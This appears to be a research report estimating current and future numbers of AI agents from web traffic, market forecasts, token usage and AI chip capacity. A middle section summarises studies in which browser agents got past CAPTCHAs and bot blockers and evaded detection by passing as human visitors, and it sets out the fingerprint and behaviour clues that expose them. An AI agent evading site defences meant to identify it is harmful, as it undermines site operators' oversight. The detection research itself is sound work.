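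Today's traffic is consistent with an equally wide range of agent counts. If agents make 1% of HTML requests and people make 42.5%, and all 6.3 billion internet users open 5 pages each, about 150,000 agents could produce that 1% by opening 5,000 pages each. At 5 pages each, it would take about 150 million agents.

Many agents rarely request web pages, and an agent that works through APIs may not request any. Osmonbekov reports that agents send 70% of the commands that the payments company Stripe receives for accessing data through an API. At Alpaca, an API brokerage firm, the agents' share of API calls rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. Agents that work only inside a company's own systems may never appear in public traffic figures.

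### What a bot request can hide

IBM's *The web’s top user?* summarises an episode of the company's podcast in which a panel of IBM staff raised related doubts. Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead, said there were "a lot of asterisks" on Cloudflare's ratio. She thinks scrapers and search indexers have long outnumbered people online and account for much of what Cloudflare counts. She called the change "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

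The composition of verified bot traffic supports her first point. She also suggested that Google's AMP feature, which serves readers stored copies of web pages, hides some human visits. That would lower the measured human share, but AMP is years old, so it can't easily explain a recent rise in the bot share.

Sandi Besen, an AI research engineer at IBM, argued that people are reaching the web in a different way. A single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. If someone who used to open five pages to choose a washing machine now asks an assistant that opens 20, human requests fall by five and bot requests rise by 20 for the same purchase. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled kinds of website fell by as much as 40% in less than a year. If assistants caused part of that fall, the bot share rose partly because people were using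 assistants instead of visiting sites themselves.

Besen's other example is the llm.txt file, a plain-text version of a site's content that an AI model can read instead of the HTML. She said that a request for such a file doesn't prove that the request came from a bot. The files probably also lead to undercounting of agents, because an HTML-only measure would miss an agent that reads the plain text instead.

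Request counts are also a poor measure of attention. Tom's Hardware notes that people spend much of their time online watching video and scrolling through feeds, which generate few page loads. A person can watch a two-hour film after opening one page, while a crawler may fetch thousands of pages in that time.

### Agents that pass as people

The errors described so far mostly make agents look more numerous than they are. But agents that use an ordinary browser can be undercounted. Claude for Chrome, for instance, is an extension that works inside the user's Chrome browser. Its requests come from the same browser and home IP address as the user's, so a network company may well class them as human. Some agents identify themselves with cryptographic signatures, but this is voluntary.

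In 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether websites could tell such agents apart. Fayolle and colleagues built ten honeysites, websites made to record their visitors. One had no defences, and the other nine used tools such as CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free bot blockers, alone or in combination. Each site showed a clock, a changing page number and a short form. The researchers sent six web agents, older scraping tools, scripted browsers and human visitors to the sites, and kept usable records of 1,383 visits.

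Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when they ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. Blocking and recognising are separate tasks, however, and the researchers did much better at recognising. They trained a classifier to name the tool behind each visit and measured how often it was right:

| Clues used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encryption settings | 45.4% |
| Internet address | 59.6% |
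| Address and encryption settings | 80.6% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

Agents running in the cloud were the easiest to spot. ChatGPT Agent always reported the same unusual screen size and 13 processor cores. Stealth modes, which are supposed to hide automation, often backfired because they produced combinations of settings that real browsers rarely have. Agents on a user's own machine were much harder to detect at the network level, and only their browser details revealed them.

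Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) studied browsing behaviour in *FP-Agent*. They ran 1,000 trials with each of seven browsing agents and asked 56 students to do the same three tasks: book a flight, shop online and reply in a forum. Browser details were less useful for identifying agents when several shared the same browser. Behaviour was much more revealing, since some agents pasted whole blocks of text or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The resulting classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

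That last comparison matters most for the traffic figures, because if deployed tools miss most browser agents, those agents are probably counted as human. However, the comparison concerns one case study, not Cloudflare's public statistics.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a classifier that distinguished six agents, people and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy on the researchers' own site. The site included odd situations, such as a button that appeared only when the mouse passed over it. After three requests, however, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was just above 60%. A network company classifying short visits would have to rely on results of that quality.

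All three results come from controlled tests on tools the researchers had chosen in advance. The human baseline of Fayolle and colleagues was a narrow sample of 40 visits from two Linux laptops. High accuracy in a balanced test also doesn't carry over to a web where agents are rare. If one visit in 1,000 came from an agent, and a classifier was wrong about 0.7% of both agent and human visits, then in 100,000 visits it would correctly flag about 99 agents and wrongly flag about 700 people. Most of the visits it counted as agents would be human.

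Fayolle and colleagues also left their sites open to any visitor between 8 January and 8 May 2026, excluding the four weeks of active tests. The visitors were mainly simple download tools, search crawlers, AI crawlers and security scanners. None clearly matched any of the web agents in the study.

This is weak evidence that agents are rare. The sites sat at a randomised address and offered nothing but clocks, so nobody had a reason to send an agent there. Crawlers and scanners look for every site they can find, whereas agents mostly visit sites they need for someone's task. The result is a fair guide to background traffic on an obscure website, but not to traffic on the sites of airlines, shops or banks, where people would use agents. Most of the recorded visits also did not run the page's code, so the researchers lacked the browser details that had worked best in their tests.

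Counting hidden agents would raise the bot share only slightly but could greatly raise the estimated number of agents. Suppose one in ten of the HTML requests that Cloudflare attributes to people came from an agent in a browser. No study shows a rate that high or rules it out. The bot share would rise from 57.5% to 61.75%, but the hidden requests alone would be about three times the rough ceiling of 1.4% for visible agentic traffic. Browser agents also work at closer to human speed. The ones Wang and colleagues tested typically needed up to three minutes per task, so each may open only a handful of pages. If each opened as many as a person does, there would be one hidden agent for every nine people, or about 700 million in all.

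## How many agents are in use and how many are forecast

Web traffic data leave the number of agents uncertain by a factor of about a thousand. Market researchers instead estimate how many agents companies have set up. One of them, International Data Corporation (IDC), which sells research on the technology industry, forecasts far fewer agents than Ngcaba does for the same year, 2029.

### IDC's billion agents

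IDC's *Agent Adoption* (December 2025) projects more than 1 billion "actively deployed" agents worldwide by 2029. That is 40 times its figure for 2025, which implies about 25 million agents that year. One chart describes the billion as agents active per day, a stricter test than the three-month window for internet users.

IDC includes four kinds of agents: those built into existing applications, such as an accounting package; standalone products; agents that businesses configure themselves with little or no programming; and agents that developers write for a single company. The post is only about businesses and doesn't mention personal assistants on phones, which could matter more than anything else in the forecast.

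A billion agents would equal about an eighth of the 8.5 billion people expected in 2029, or a seventh of the 6.9 billion internet users. By IDC's count, even the mildest version of Ngcaba's forecast fails. IDC's number multiplies by about two and a half each year, and it would have to quadruple each year to match the number of internet users by 2029. If IDC's growth rate continued after 2029, agents would outnumber both internet users and the world's population in 2032.

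Three years is not a large miss, given how little anyone knows about how many agents there were in 2025. If there were 175 million that year instead of 25 million, they would outnumber internet users by 2029 at IDC's growth rate.

IDC does not appear to have revised the forecast since. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026), a set of IDC slides that includes survey results from March 2026, repeats every headline figure and still dates the model to December 2025. Perilli also predicts that standalone and custom-configured agents will come to dominate the total.

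### Seventeen tokens per action

The same model puts the work of those billion agents at 217 billion actions and 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day. Simple division gives the workload of an average agent:

217 billion actions ÷ 1 billion agents = 217 actions per agent per day

3.7 trillion tokens ÷ 1 billion agents = 3,700 tokens per agent per day

3,700 tokens ÷ 217 actions ≈ 17 tokens per action

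Seventeen tokens is about a dozen words, hardly enough for an agent booking a dental appointment to write one request to the calendar. The agent also has to read its instructions, the list of tools and the record of the job so far.

OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through a single API. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) presents measurements of real use from December 2025 to November 2026. In October 2026, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, 23 times what IDC's average agent would use in a day.

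According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), just under 90% of agents' tokens in September were text that the model had already processed and the provider had stored, while only about 1% were output. Even if only output is counted, 1% of 86,200 tokens is about 860, which is about 50 times IDC's figure for an entire action.

IDC's forecast for the world total looks just as small. OpenRouter handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, and agents accounted for 79% of that month's tokens. That is about 28 trillion agent tokens a day on one platform, over seven times IDC's 2029 forecast for the whole world. In June, when OpenRouter was much smaller, its chief operating officer put its share of global inference at roughly 1%, according to SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*.

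IDC's total was arguably too low when it appeared. Yang (2026) writes in *Machine Economy Rising*, a report for the investment-data company PitchBook, that Google processed 480 trillion tokens in May 2025. That is about 15 trillion a day, although it covers all uses of Google's models, not only agents.

The problem may be the unit. "Tokens/calls" combines two very different quantities, and Perilli's slides use "tokens/day" in the headline but "tokens/calls" in the notes. Seventeen model calls per action would be believable. But IDC also gives a cost of just over $68 billion a year, so both readings can be tested against the $0.12 per million tokens that agents' operators paid on OpenRouter in early November.

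If IDC's figure of 3.7 trillion counts tokens, its $68 billion a year implies a price of about $50 per million tokens, some 400 times OpenRouter's. If it counts calls of 86,200 tokens each, they would cost about $14 trillion a year at OpenRouter's price, or 200 times IDC's spending figure. Neither reading works, but IDC's other figures are more sensible. At OpenRouter's price, $68 billion a year would buy about 7,000 tokens for each of the 217 billion daily actions, which is reasonable for a simple business agent.

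So the error is probably in the token total. At the request size OpenRouter measured, that total would support only about 200,000 agents making 217 requests a day. OpenRouter's customers may well run agents that use more tokens than those in an average business, but that can't explain a gap of several thousandfold.

The figure of one billion agents could still be right, since it probably comes from estimates of adoption and not from tokens. But the model is harder to trust, because outsiders can't check the agent count directly and the one part they can check is wrong by a wide margin.

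### Estimating agents from their tokens

Ngcaba predicted in East London that tokens would become the internet's dominant language. On OpenRouter, agents first used more tokens than people on 6 February 2026, and by the week of 23 November they were using 8.3 times as many. Agents use more tokens despite making only 21% of the requests because their requests are much longer.

OpenRouter classifies API keys, the credentials that customers use to send requests, so these figures don't include a number of agents. It scores each key from 0 to 1 on seven signals, including how often the key calls tools and how quickly one request follows another. It labels a key "agentic" if the score is 0.5 or more and "human" if the score is below 0.25. One agentic key might belong to a hobbyist with a single agent or to a company running ten thousand agents.

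The measurements do allow a rough estimate of how many agents run at once. Dividing 28 trillion tokens by 86,200 gives about 330 million agent requests a day. The median gap between an agent's requests was 8.5 seconds, so an agent that never stopped would make about 10,000 a day:

330 million requests ÷ 10,000 requests per agent ≈ 33,000 agents running around the clock

If OpenRouter still accounts for 1% of global inference, and agents are equally common in the other 99%, about 3.3 million agents are running at an average moment, or roughly one for every 500 people online. Both assumptions are shaky, and OpenRouter's share has probably changed since June. The average gap between requests is also likely to be longer than the median, which would mean more agents. But even if the true number were ten times as high, there would be only one agent for every 50 people online.

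To overtake people on this measure by 2029, the number of concurrent agents would have to grow almost 600-fold, or about eightfold a year for three years. Agents' weekly tokens on OpenRouter rose about 190-fold between the start of December 2025 and late November 2026. Some of that rise came from longer requests and some from customers who moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere, so the number of agents worldwide can't have grown nearly as fast. Still, these figures don't rule out eightfold growth a year.

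Companies that host agents could replace these guesses with a count, but they tend to publish measures of activity. Yang reports that Salesforce, which sells business software, processed almost 1 trillion API calls in the first quarter of 2026, and that 330 Google Cloud customers each used more than 1 trillion tokens in a year. Yang also found 12,594 MCP servers in an index in June, but these are connectors, not agents. Moltbook did publish a count of agents, as discussed earlier.

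### A forecast in the trillions

*When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger forecast of 50 to 100 billion agents in 2026 and 2 to 5 trillion by 2036. It appeared in November 2025, the month of Ngcaba's East London talk. Engineers from the chipmaker AMD and the telecoms company Ericsson helped write the paper, which is mainly about whether networks can carry the traffic.

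Their basic model multiplies the number of connected devices by the number of agents per device, where t is the number of years after 2026:

devices = 25 billion × 1.05^t

agents per device = 2 × 50^(t/10)

For 2029, the model gives 28.9 billion devices with about 6.5 agents each, or 187 billion agents. That would be 22 for every person alive, enough to support even Ngcaba's claim that humanity will be a fraction of the number of agents. On these figures, his forecast that agents will outnumber people would have been true before he made it, since the model starts with 50 billion agents in 2026, or six for every person.

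The number of agents grows by about 55% a year in this model, compared with about 150% in IDC's. Almost all of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the starting number. IDC's growth path implies about 63 million agents in 2026, roughly one eight-hundredth of the 50 billion that Refai-Ahmed and colleagues start with.

The paper offers very little evidence for that 50 billion. It cites Ericsson's June 2025 mobility report and a 2023 IoT Analytics report on connected devices for the range of 50 to 100 billion. To support its claim that agents will outnumber devices by two to five times in 2026, it cites the IoT Analytics report again, a review of research on how companies adopt AI, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. None of these is a census of AI agents. The device numbers have a real basis, but the ratio of two agents per device and its rise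 to 100 are assumptions.

Refai-Ahmed and colleagues say they validated the model against industry data from 2015 to 2023. Such data can test the forecasts for devices and traffic, but hardly any AI agents existed in those years.

Their definition is also far broader than the usual one, covering chatbots, "embedded inference units" and microservices, which are small programs that each do one job within a larger system. A doorbell camera that recognises faces seems to qualify, though it pursues no goal and calls no tools. There may conceivably be 50 billion such programs, but they aren't the assistants Ngcaba described.

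The claim of 50 billion agents in 2026 fails a simple test if "agents" has its ordinary meaning. OpenRouter's estimate of its market share implies that the world processed about 400 trillion tokens a day in June. If 50 billion agents had used all of them, each would have used 8,000 tokens a day, less than a tenth of what one typical agent request uses.

The other test uses the paper's own figures for network traffic. The model assigns each agent 2 gigabytes a day, so 50 billion agents would move 100 exabytes a day (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). But the paper's review of earlier work puts worldwide traffic in 2026 at 0.5 to 1 exabyte a day. That would be enough for 250 to 500 million agents if people used none of it.

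Refai-Ahmed and colleagues also offer two curves on which growth slows as the number of agents approaches a ceiling of 5 trillion. The logistic curve gives about 160 billion agents in 2029. The other, a Gompertz curve, appears to contain a mistake. With the same growth rate and a starting count of 50 billion, the printed formula gives less than one agent in 2029. It seems to be missing a second logarithm, and adding it raises the 2029 figure to about 1.2 trillion. The paper's forecast for 2029 therefore depends heavily on which curve is used.

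### A narrower class

Shiller's forecast covers a longer period and is far lower. The traits that can qualify a system as one of his "digital minds" are stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the capacity to learn, and general intelligence. An agent that reconciles invoices and has no personality would score poorly, so his totals should be lower than a count of all agents.

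He estimates demand by predicting how many people or companies would adopt each possible use. Separately, he estimates supply from the growth of computing power. Together, these estimates suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He says a 95% confidence interval would span several orders of magnitude.

Shiller's breakdown of digital minds by type is more useful for Ngcaba's forecast than the totals. In the median case, most digital minds are consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. Shiller expects the number in social roles to depend on the number of people, since each person has time for a limited number of companions. Systems that replace office workers or take part in simulations have no such limit, and they account for most of the very high totals in his less likely scenarios. If agents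 are to outnumber people a hundred to one, most of them will probably have to do work that no individual person follows.

### How much work people hand over

Yang estimates that about $20 trillion of the world's annual spending on software and knowledge work is exposed to AI, and that agents so far do about 1% of that work, worth $200 billion. Forsy, a startup that develops technology for agents, estimates that they do 1.0% of digital work in the United States and 0.5% in Japan.

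If agents do an estimated 1% of the work today, the amount they do could grow a hundredfold. Suppose the 63 million agents on IDC's path for 2026 do all of that 1%, and the number of agents grows in proportion to the work they do. Doing the entire $20 trillion of work would then take 6.3 billion agents, slightly fewer than the number of internet users expected in 2029. This calculation is crude, because better agents might each do more, or companies might split the work among many small ones. But it suggests that today's office work would not easily require more agents than there are people online, even if agents did all of it.

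Agents are unlikely to take all of it in three years. Yang scored 40 agent products from 1 to 5, and they averaged 3.2 for autonomy. Agents typically got stuck when they couldn't read the format of the information, when they lacked the credentials to proceed, or when a payment needed a person.

Surveys of workers also show that AI helps with tasks more often than it takes them over. For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults in July about ten common tasks. One in five said AI now does most or all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common example was analysing data, at 7.1%.

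For any single task, though, AI usually did only part of the work. Among people who design software, 57% used AI for it, but only 10% let it do all or nearly all of the work. For each of the other nine tasks, fewer than 7% delegated that much. Epoch AI also asked about AI in general rather than agents, so an unknown portion of this delegated work went to chatbots. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) lists searching for information as the most common use of AI at work, at 37%, followed by writing and generating ideas, all of which a chatbot can do.

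Dou's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports* gives IDC's March 2026 forecast that China will have more than 350 million active business agents by 2031. That would be one for every four people, two years after Ngcaba's deadline. At 135% growth a year, the forecast implies about 5 million agents in 2026. IDC expects most of the increase to come from agents that staff assemble without writing code, which would rise from 3 million to 200 million.

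### From hundreds of millions to billions

Business agents alone are therefore unlikely to outnumber people by 2029, but personal agents might. A company has to choose, configure and pay for an agent, while a phone maker can turn an existing voice assistant into one with a software update and reach hundreds of millions of people without their requesting it. Makers of browsers, email programs and banking apps can do the same. Each user's assistant would then count as a separate deployed agent.

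The potential audience is already large. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports a survey of more than 2,000 US adults, half of whom had used AI tools in the past week. Suppose that half of the world's 6.9 billion internet users do so by 2029, which is generous given how much poorer most of them are than Americans. That would make 3.45 billion AI users, and the total then depends on how many agents each one has:

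| Personal agents per AI user | Personal agents | Total with IDC's 1 billion business agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 billion | 4.5 billion | Fewer than internet users |
| 2 | 6.9 billion | 7.9 billion | More than internet users, fewer than everyone alive |
| 5 | 17 billion | 18 billion | About two for every person alive |
| 25 | 86 billion | 87 billion | About ten for every person alive |

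The mild version of the forecast depends on whether a typical AI user has one agent or two. Someone could easily have two, one on a phone and another in the office email program. Ngcaba's stronger claim, read as ten agents per person, would require about 25 for each AI user, which would mean an agent in nearly every app they open.

The industry may not develop that way. MCP lets a single assistant use a calendar, a bank and a shop without any of the three supplying its own agent. If people come to prefer one assistant for everything, the number of agents could stay close to the number of users however much work they do, but it could be many times higher if every software company insists on its own agent.

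Bundling also produces many agents that nobody uses. A phone assistant that only sets alarms would not meet the standard of two linked tool calls, and one that its owner ignored for three months would no longer be counted. Idle assistants need almost no computing power, so a chip shortage would barely reduce the number of deployed agents, though it could sharply limit how many run at once.

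## How many agents the world's AI chips could run

A running agent occupies part of an AI chip, so the supply of chips limits how many agents can run at once. Jason Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated this limit in *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, published on 2 October 2026. Those chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents built on frontier models, the most capable current models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. They could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model from China.

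At most about 1.7 billion people are online at any moment. The world's AI chips could run between a fiftieth and a tenth as many agents if the agents used frontier models, and slightly more agents than people if they used DeepSeek's model. These figures estimate capacity, not how many agents anyone will run.

### Why memory sets the limit

An AI chip runs a model by fetching numbers and doing arithmetic with them. It stores the numbers in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory next to the processor. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long the fetching and the arithmetic each take for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

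Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store the intermediate results for every token in a "KV cache". In decoding, the model writes its output, and for each new token the chips must read the weights and the cache from memory again. Epoch AI finds that arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, whereas memory limits the speed of decoding. The approximate rule for decoding is:

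seconds per token = (weights + sessions × cache per session) ÷ memory bandwidth

The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, and one reading of them serves every running session. But each session needs its own cache, because it has its own record of its job. By Epoch AI's figures, a cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, so an agent request of 86,200 tokens, the average on OpenRouter, would need about 3 gigabytes.

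A rack of 72 GB300s, a recent Nvidia GPU, has 20.7 terabytes of HBM. With the weights loaded, it has room for about 6,700 such caches, or 93 per GPU. Reading the full rack's memory at its maximum of 576 terabytes a second takes 36 milliseconds, so no session could get more than 28 tokens a second. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 real test runs and found that systems achieved only about 30% of the maximum bandwidth. That would cut the speed to about 8 tokens a second, below the 35 that Epoch AI considers the minimum for users.

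Operators can recover much of that speed through speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This roughly triples decoding speed. Without it, operators have to run fewer agents per chip or accept slower ones.

The chips can run far fewer sessions when each request includes a long record. Epoch AI estimated that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion output tokens a second if they all ran Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 tokens of input per request. That is enough for about 570 million sessions at 35 tokens a second each. With 128,000 tokens of input, the total falls to 500 million tokens a second, or about 14 million sessions. A record 16 times as long thus cuts the number of sessions by a factor of 40.

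That calculation treats every request as new, but agents mostly reread stored text. This takes less arithmetic but more memory. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents' demand for cache could worsen an existing shortage of memory chips.

### From memory shipments to agents

HBM is also the scarcest ingredient in making AI chips, which is why Li started with it. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise the method. Li took projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many GB300-equivalent GPUs manufacturers could build with them. He then multiplied:

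concurrent agents = GB300-equivalent GPUs × agents per GPU

The common unit is needed because AI chips differ greatly and Nvidia is not the only supplier. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Even past shipments are partly estimates. Epoch AI has to model how Nvidia's sales split between two older GPUs, the H100 and H200, because Nvidia's accounts combine them and they have different amounts of memory.

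Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. This matches this report's definition of a concurrent agent, except that Li and Bye would probably count a controller and its 20 sub-agents as 21 agents.

The number of agents each GPU can run depends on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the lowest of the five models in Li's comparison, and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the highest. The choice of model therefore changes the total by a factor of 30 to 60, more than any other assumption in the estimate.

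For the DeepSeek figure, Li used what he and Bye call "serving benchmarks", tests of how many sessions a system can handle. One such test is AA-AgentPerf, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware. It replays real coding sessions and finds the largest number that can run at once while meeting targets for speed and the delay before the first token. According to NVIDIA, the first round used DeepSeek V4 Pro, with targets of 20 and 60 tokens a second for each agent.

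A GB300 managed 57.5 agents per GPU in that test, compared with 1.4 for the older H200, as reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If Li used a similar figure, his 1.9 billion agents imply about 33 million GB300-equivalents:

1.9 billion agents ÷ 57.5 agents per GPU ≈ 33 million GPUs

The frontier range of 33 to 171 million agents works out to between one and five agents for each of the 33 million GPUs. An agent on one of the largest models may therefore take up an entire GPU that could instead run more than 50 agents on DeepSeek's model. Leaving out chips shipped before 2025 seems to make little difference, since a million H200s would add only 1.4 million agents.

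### Every chip, all day

Li calculates the totals as if all of these chips ran agents around the clock, but companies also use them to train models, run experiments, answer chatbot questions and generate video. Li and Bye apply a lower share, 20%, only when estimating revenue from inference, so it doesn't reduce the number of agents in their headline figures.

Readers can multiply the totals by a smaller share of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power for inference in 2025, including inference for chatbots.

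| Share of chips running agents | Agents on frontier models | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in Li's totals | 33–171 million | 1.9 billion |
| 44%, OpenAI's inference share in 2025 | 15–75 million | 840 million |
| 20%, as in the revenue estimate | 7–34 million | 380 million |

The lower range, for frontier models, may still be too high, because much of the hardware in Li's total may never run those models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google and others also run very capable models, but Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

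Li and Bye also convert the number of agents into an equivalent number of workers. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. This comparison covers only hours, and Li and Bye point out that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

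### An earlier estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025 Epoch AI made a rougher estimate that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The first step in that estimate was OpenAI's daily token output. OpenAI had roughly 480,000 H100-equivalent GPUs for inference, which could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5, its main model at the time. A separate calculation from ChatGPT's message counts gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 19 trillion.

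It then estimated in two ways how many tokens equal one person's working day. The first was based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours and would give OpenAI about 80 million digital workers. The second was based on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, for which GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which would give OpenAI only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million combines the two methods.

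A digital worker in this sense is an amount of output, while an agent in the 2026 report is a running session. If OpenAI doubled the speed of every session, it would have twice as many digital workers but the same number of agents. The difference between 7 million and 171 million therefore doesn't measure growth. The first figure also covers only one company, while the second covers the world.

### If agents run for 15 minutes a day

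Since idle agents need almost no chip time, many deployed agents can share one slot, meaning the capacity to run one agent. Epoch AI's estimate stops at concurrent agents, and the calculations in the rest of this section extend its figures without being its results. The first is:

deployed agents = concurrent agents ÷ duty cycle

An agent that runs for 15 minutes a day has a duty cycle of 1/96, or about 1%, so each slot can serve 96 such agents. At that rate, 33 to 171 million slots could serve 3.2 to 16 billion agents. The lower figure is less than half of the 6.9 billion internet users expected in 2029, and the upper one is nearly twice the world's population.

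| Running time per deployed agent per day | Deployed agents on frontier models | Deployed agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9.5–49 billion | 550 billion |
| 15 minutes | 3.2–16 billion | 180 billion |
| 50 minutes | 1–4.9 billion | 55 billion |
| 8 hours | 0.1–0.5 billion | 5.7 billion |

The holiday errand in Durban took 50 minutes of running time, so it belongs in the third row. If every assistant did one such errand a day, the chips could support fewer than one assistant per internet user on a frontier model and about eight per user on DeepSeek's model.

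These totals assume that demand is constant throughout the day. If peak demand is three times the average, operators need three times as many slots, and some slots are idle at night. The range for 15 minutes a day then falls to between 1.1 and 5.5 billion, below the number of internet users. Time zones even out demand somewhat, and operators can move non-urgent work to quieter hours. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at peak times and encouraged them to use its models at other times.

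Ngcaba's stronger claim, read as ten deployed agents per person, requires about 85 billion agents. With 171 million slots, each agent could run for just under three minutes a day, and with 33 million, for about 34 seconds. With the 1.9 billion slots on DeepSeek's model, each could run for 32 minutes. The chips shipped through 2027 could therefore support even that many agents if each needed little computing power or was rarely busy, and manufacturers will ship two more years' worth of chips before the end of 2029.

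### How long until running agents outnumber people online

For agents running at the same moment, idleness doesn't help, so the question is how fast capacity grows. If there are N agents now and their number multiplies by g each year, the time they take to reach a human total H is:

years = ln(H ÷ N) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The main difficulty is choosing g, because Epoch AI publishes several growth rates that measure different things.

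The fastest growth estimate uses an index described by Li (2026) in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Chip comparisons usually count only arithmetic operations per second, but this index also includes memory and communication between chips. Using the index and chip sales data, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while arithmetic capacity alone had grown 2.6-fold.

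In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson found a slower rate, with the world's total AI computing power growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The table starts at the end of 2027 and uses the totals expected in 2029 of up to 1.9 billion people online at once and 8.5 billion people alive.

| Yearly growth | 171 million to 1.9 billion | 33 million to 1.9 billion | 171 million to 8.5 billion | 33 million to 8.5 billion |
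|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6× | 1.6 years | 2.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 3.3× | 2.0 years | 3.4 years | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 2.6× | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 4.1 years | 5.8 years |

Ngcaba's deadline is the end of 2029, two years after the starting point. Only the top of Li's range combined with the fastest growth clearly meets it, with a crossover around August 2029. If growth is 3.3× a year, the top of the range reaches the crossover almost exactly at the deadline. From the bottom of the range, even the fastest growth delays the crossover until the second half of 2030, and meeting the deadline would require growth of about 7.6× a year.

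The two right-hand columns compare the number of running agents with the number of people alive, which is a stricter test than the forecast requires. None of the cases in those columns falls before 2030.

Giving agents a smaller share of the chips delays the crossover further. If they get only 44%, as in the OpenAI example, each figure in the top row rises by about half a year, and the best case just misses the deadline. A 20% share adds about a year.

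If every chip ran agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap model, there would be 1.9 billion agents, growing to match the number of people online by the end of 2027. With 44% of the chips, they would reach that number in mid-2028 at 4.6× growth and in late 2028 at 2.6×. Based on hardware alone, the forecast for running agents is very plausible with cheap models and rather unlikely with frontier ones.

### Whether 4.6× a year can last

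The growth rate of 4.6× comes from a single year. Dividing it by the 2.6× growth in arithmetic gives about 1.8, the improvement in agent capacity per unit of arithmetic. Much of that improvement probably came from replacing older GPUs like the H200 with systems like the GB300, which are far better suited to agents. The next generation of chips could bring a similar gain, but a gain of that size would have to come every year for the 4.6× rate to hold.

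Growth in arithmetic capacity may be slowing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will approach 2.5× a year too, because recent sales make up most of the stock. The average of 3.3× since 2022 includes the earlier surge, so 2.6× is probably a better guide to 2028 and 2029, unless chips keep improving for agents in particular.

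The falling cost of AI could push the number of agents much higher. According to Stewart, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter over the past three years. That is around a 13-fold drop each year, four times as fast as the decline for DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries. They measured it on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, so the decline may differ for practical tasks such as booking through a badly designed website.

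In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline, with the price of a given level of benchmark performance falling 5- to 10-fold a year. Even at that rate, an agent with today's abilities would be 25 to 100 times cheaper in two years. In Li's comparison, the number of agents a chip can run already differs by about that much between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

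Multiplying the 13-fold fall in cost by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity would count some progress twice, since better chips are one reason costs fall. Prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits, which doesn't free any memory. It is safer to conclude that the small-model end of Li's range will become more relevant as small models acquire abilities that only the largest models have now. In cybersecurity, for instance, the best open model scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI.

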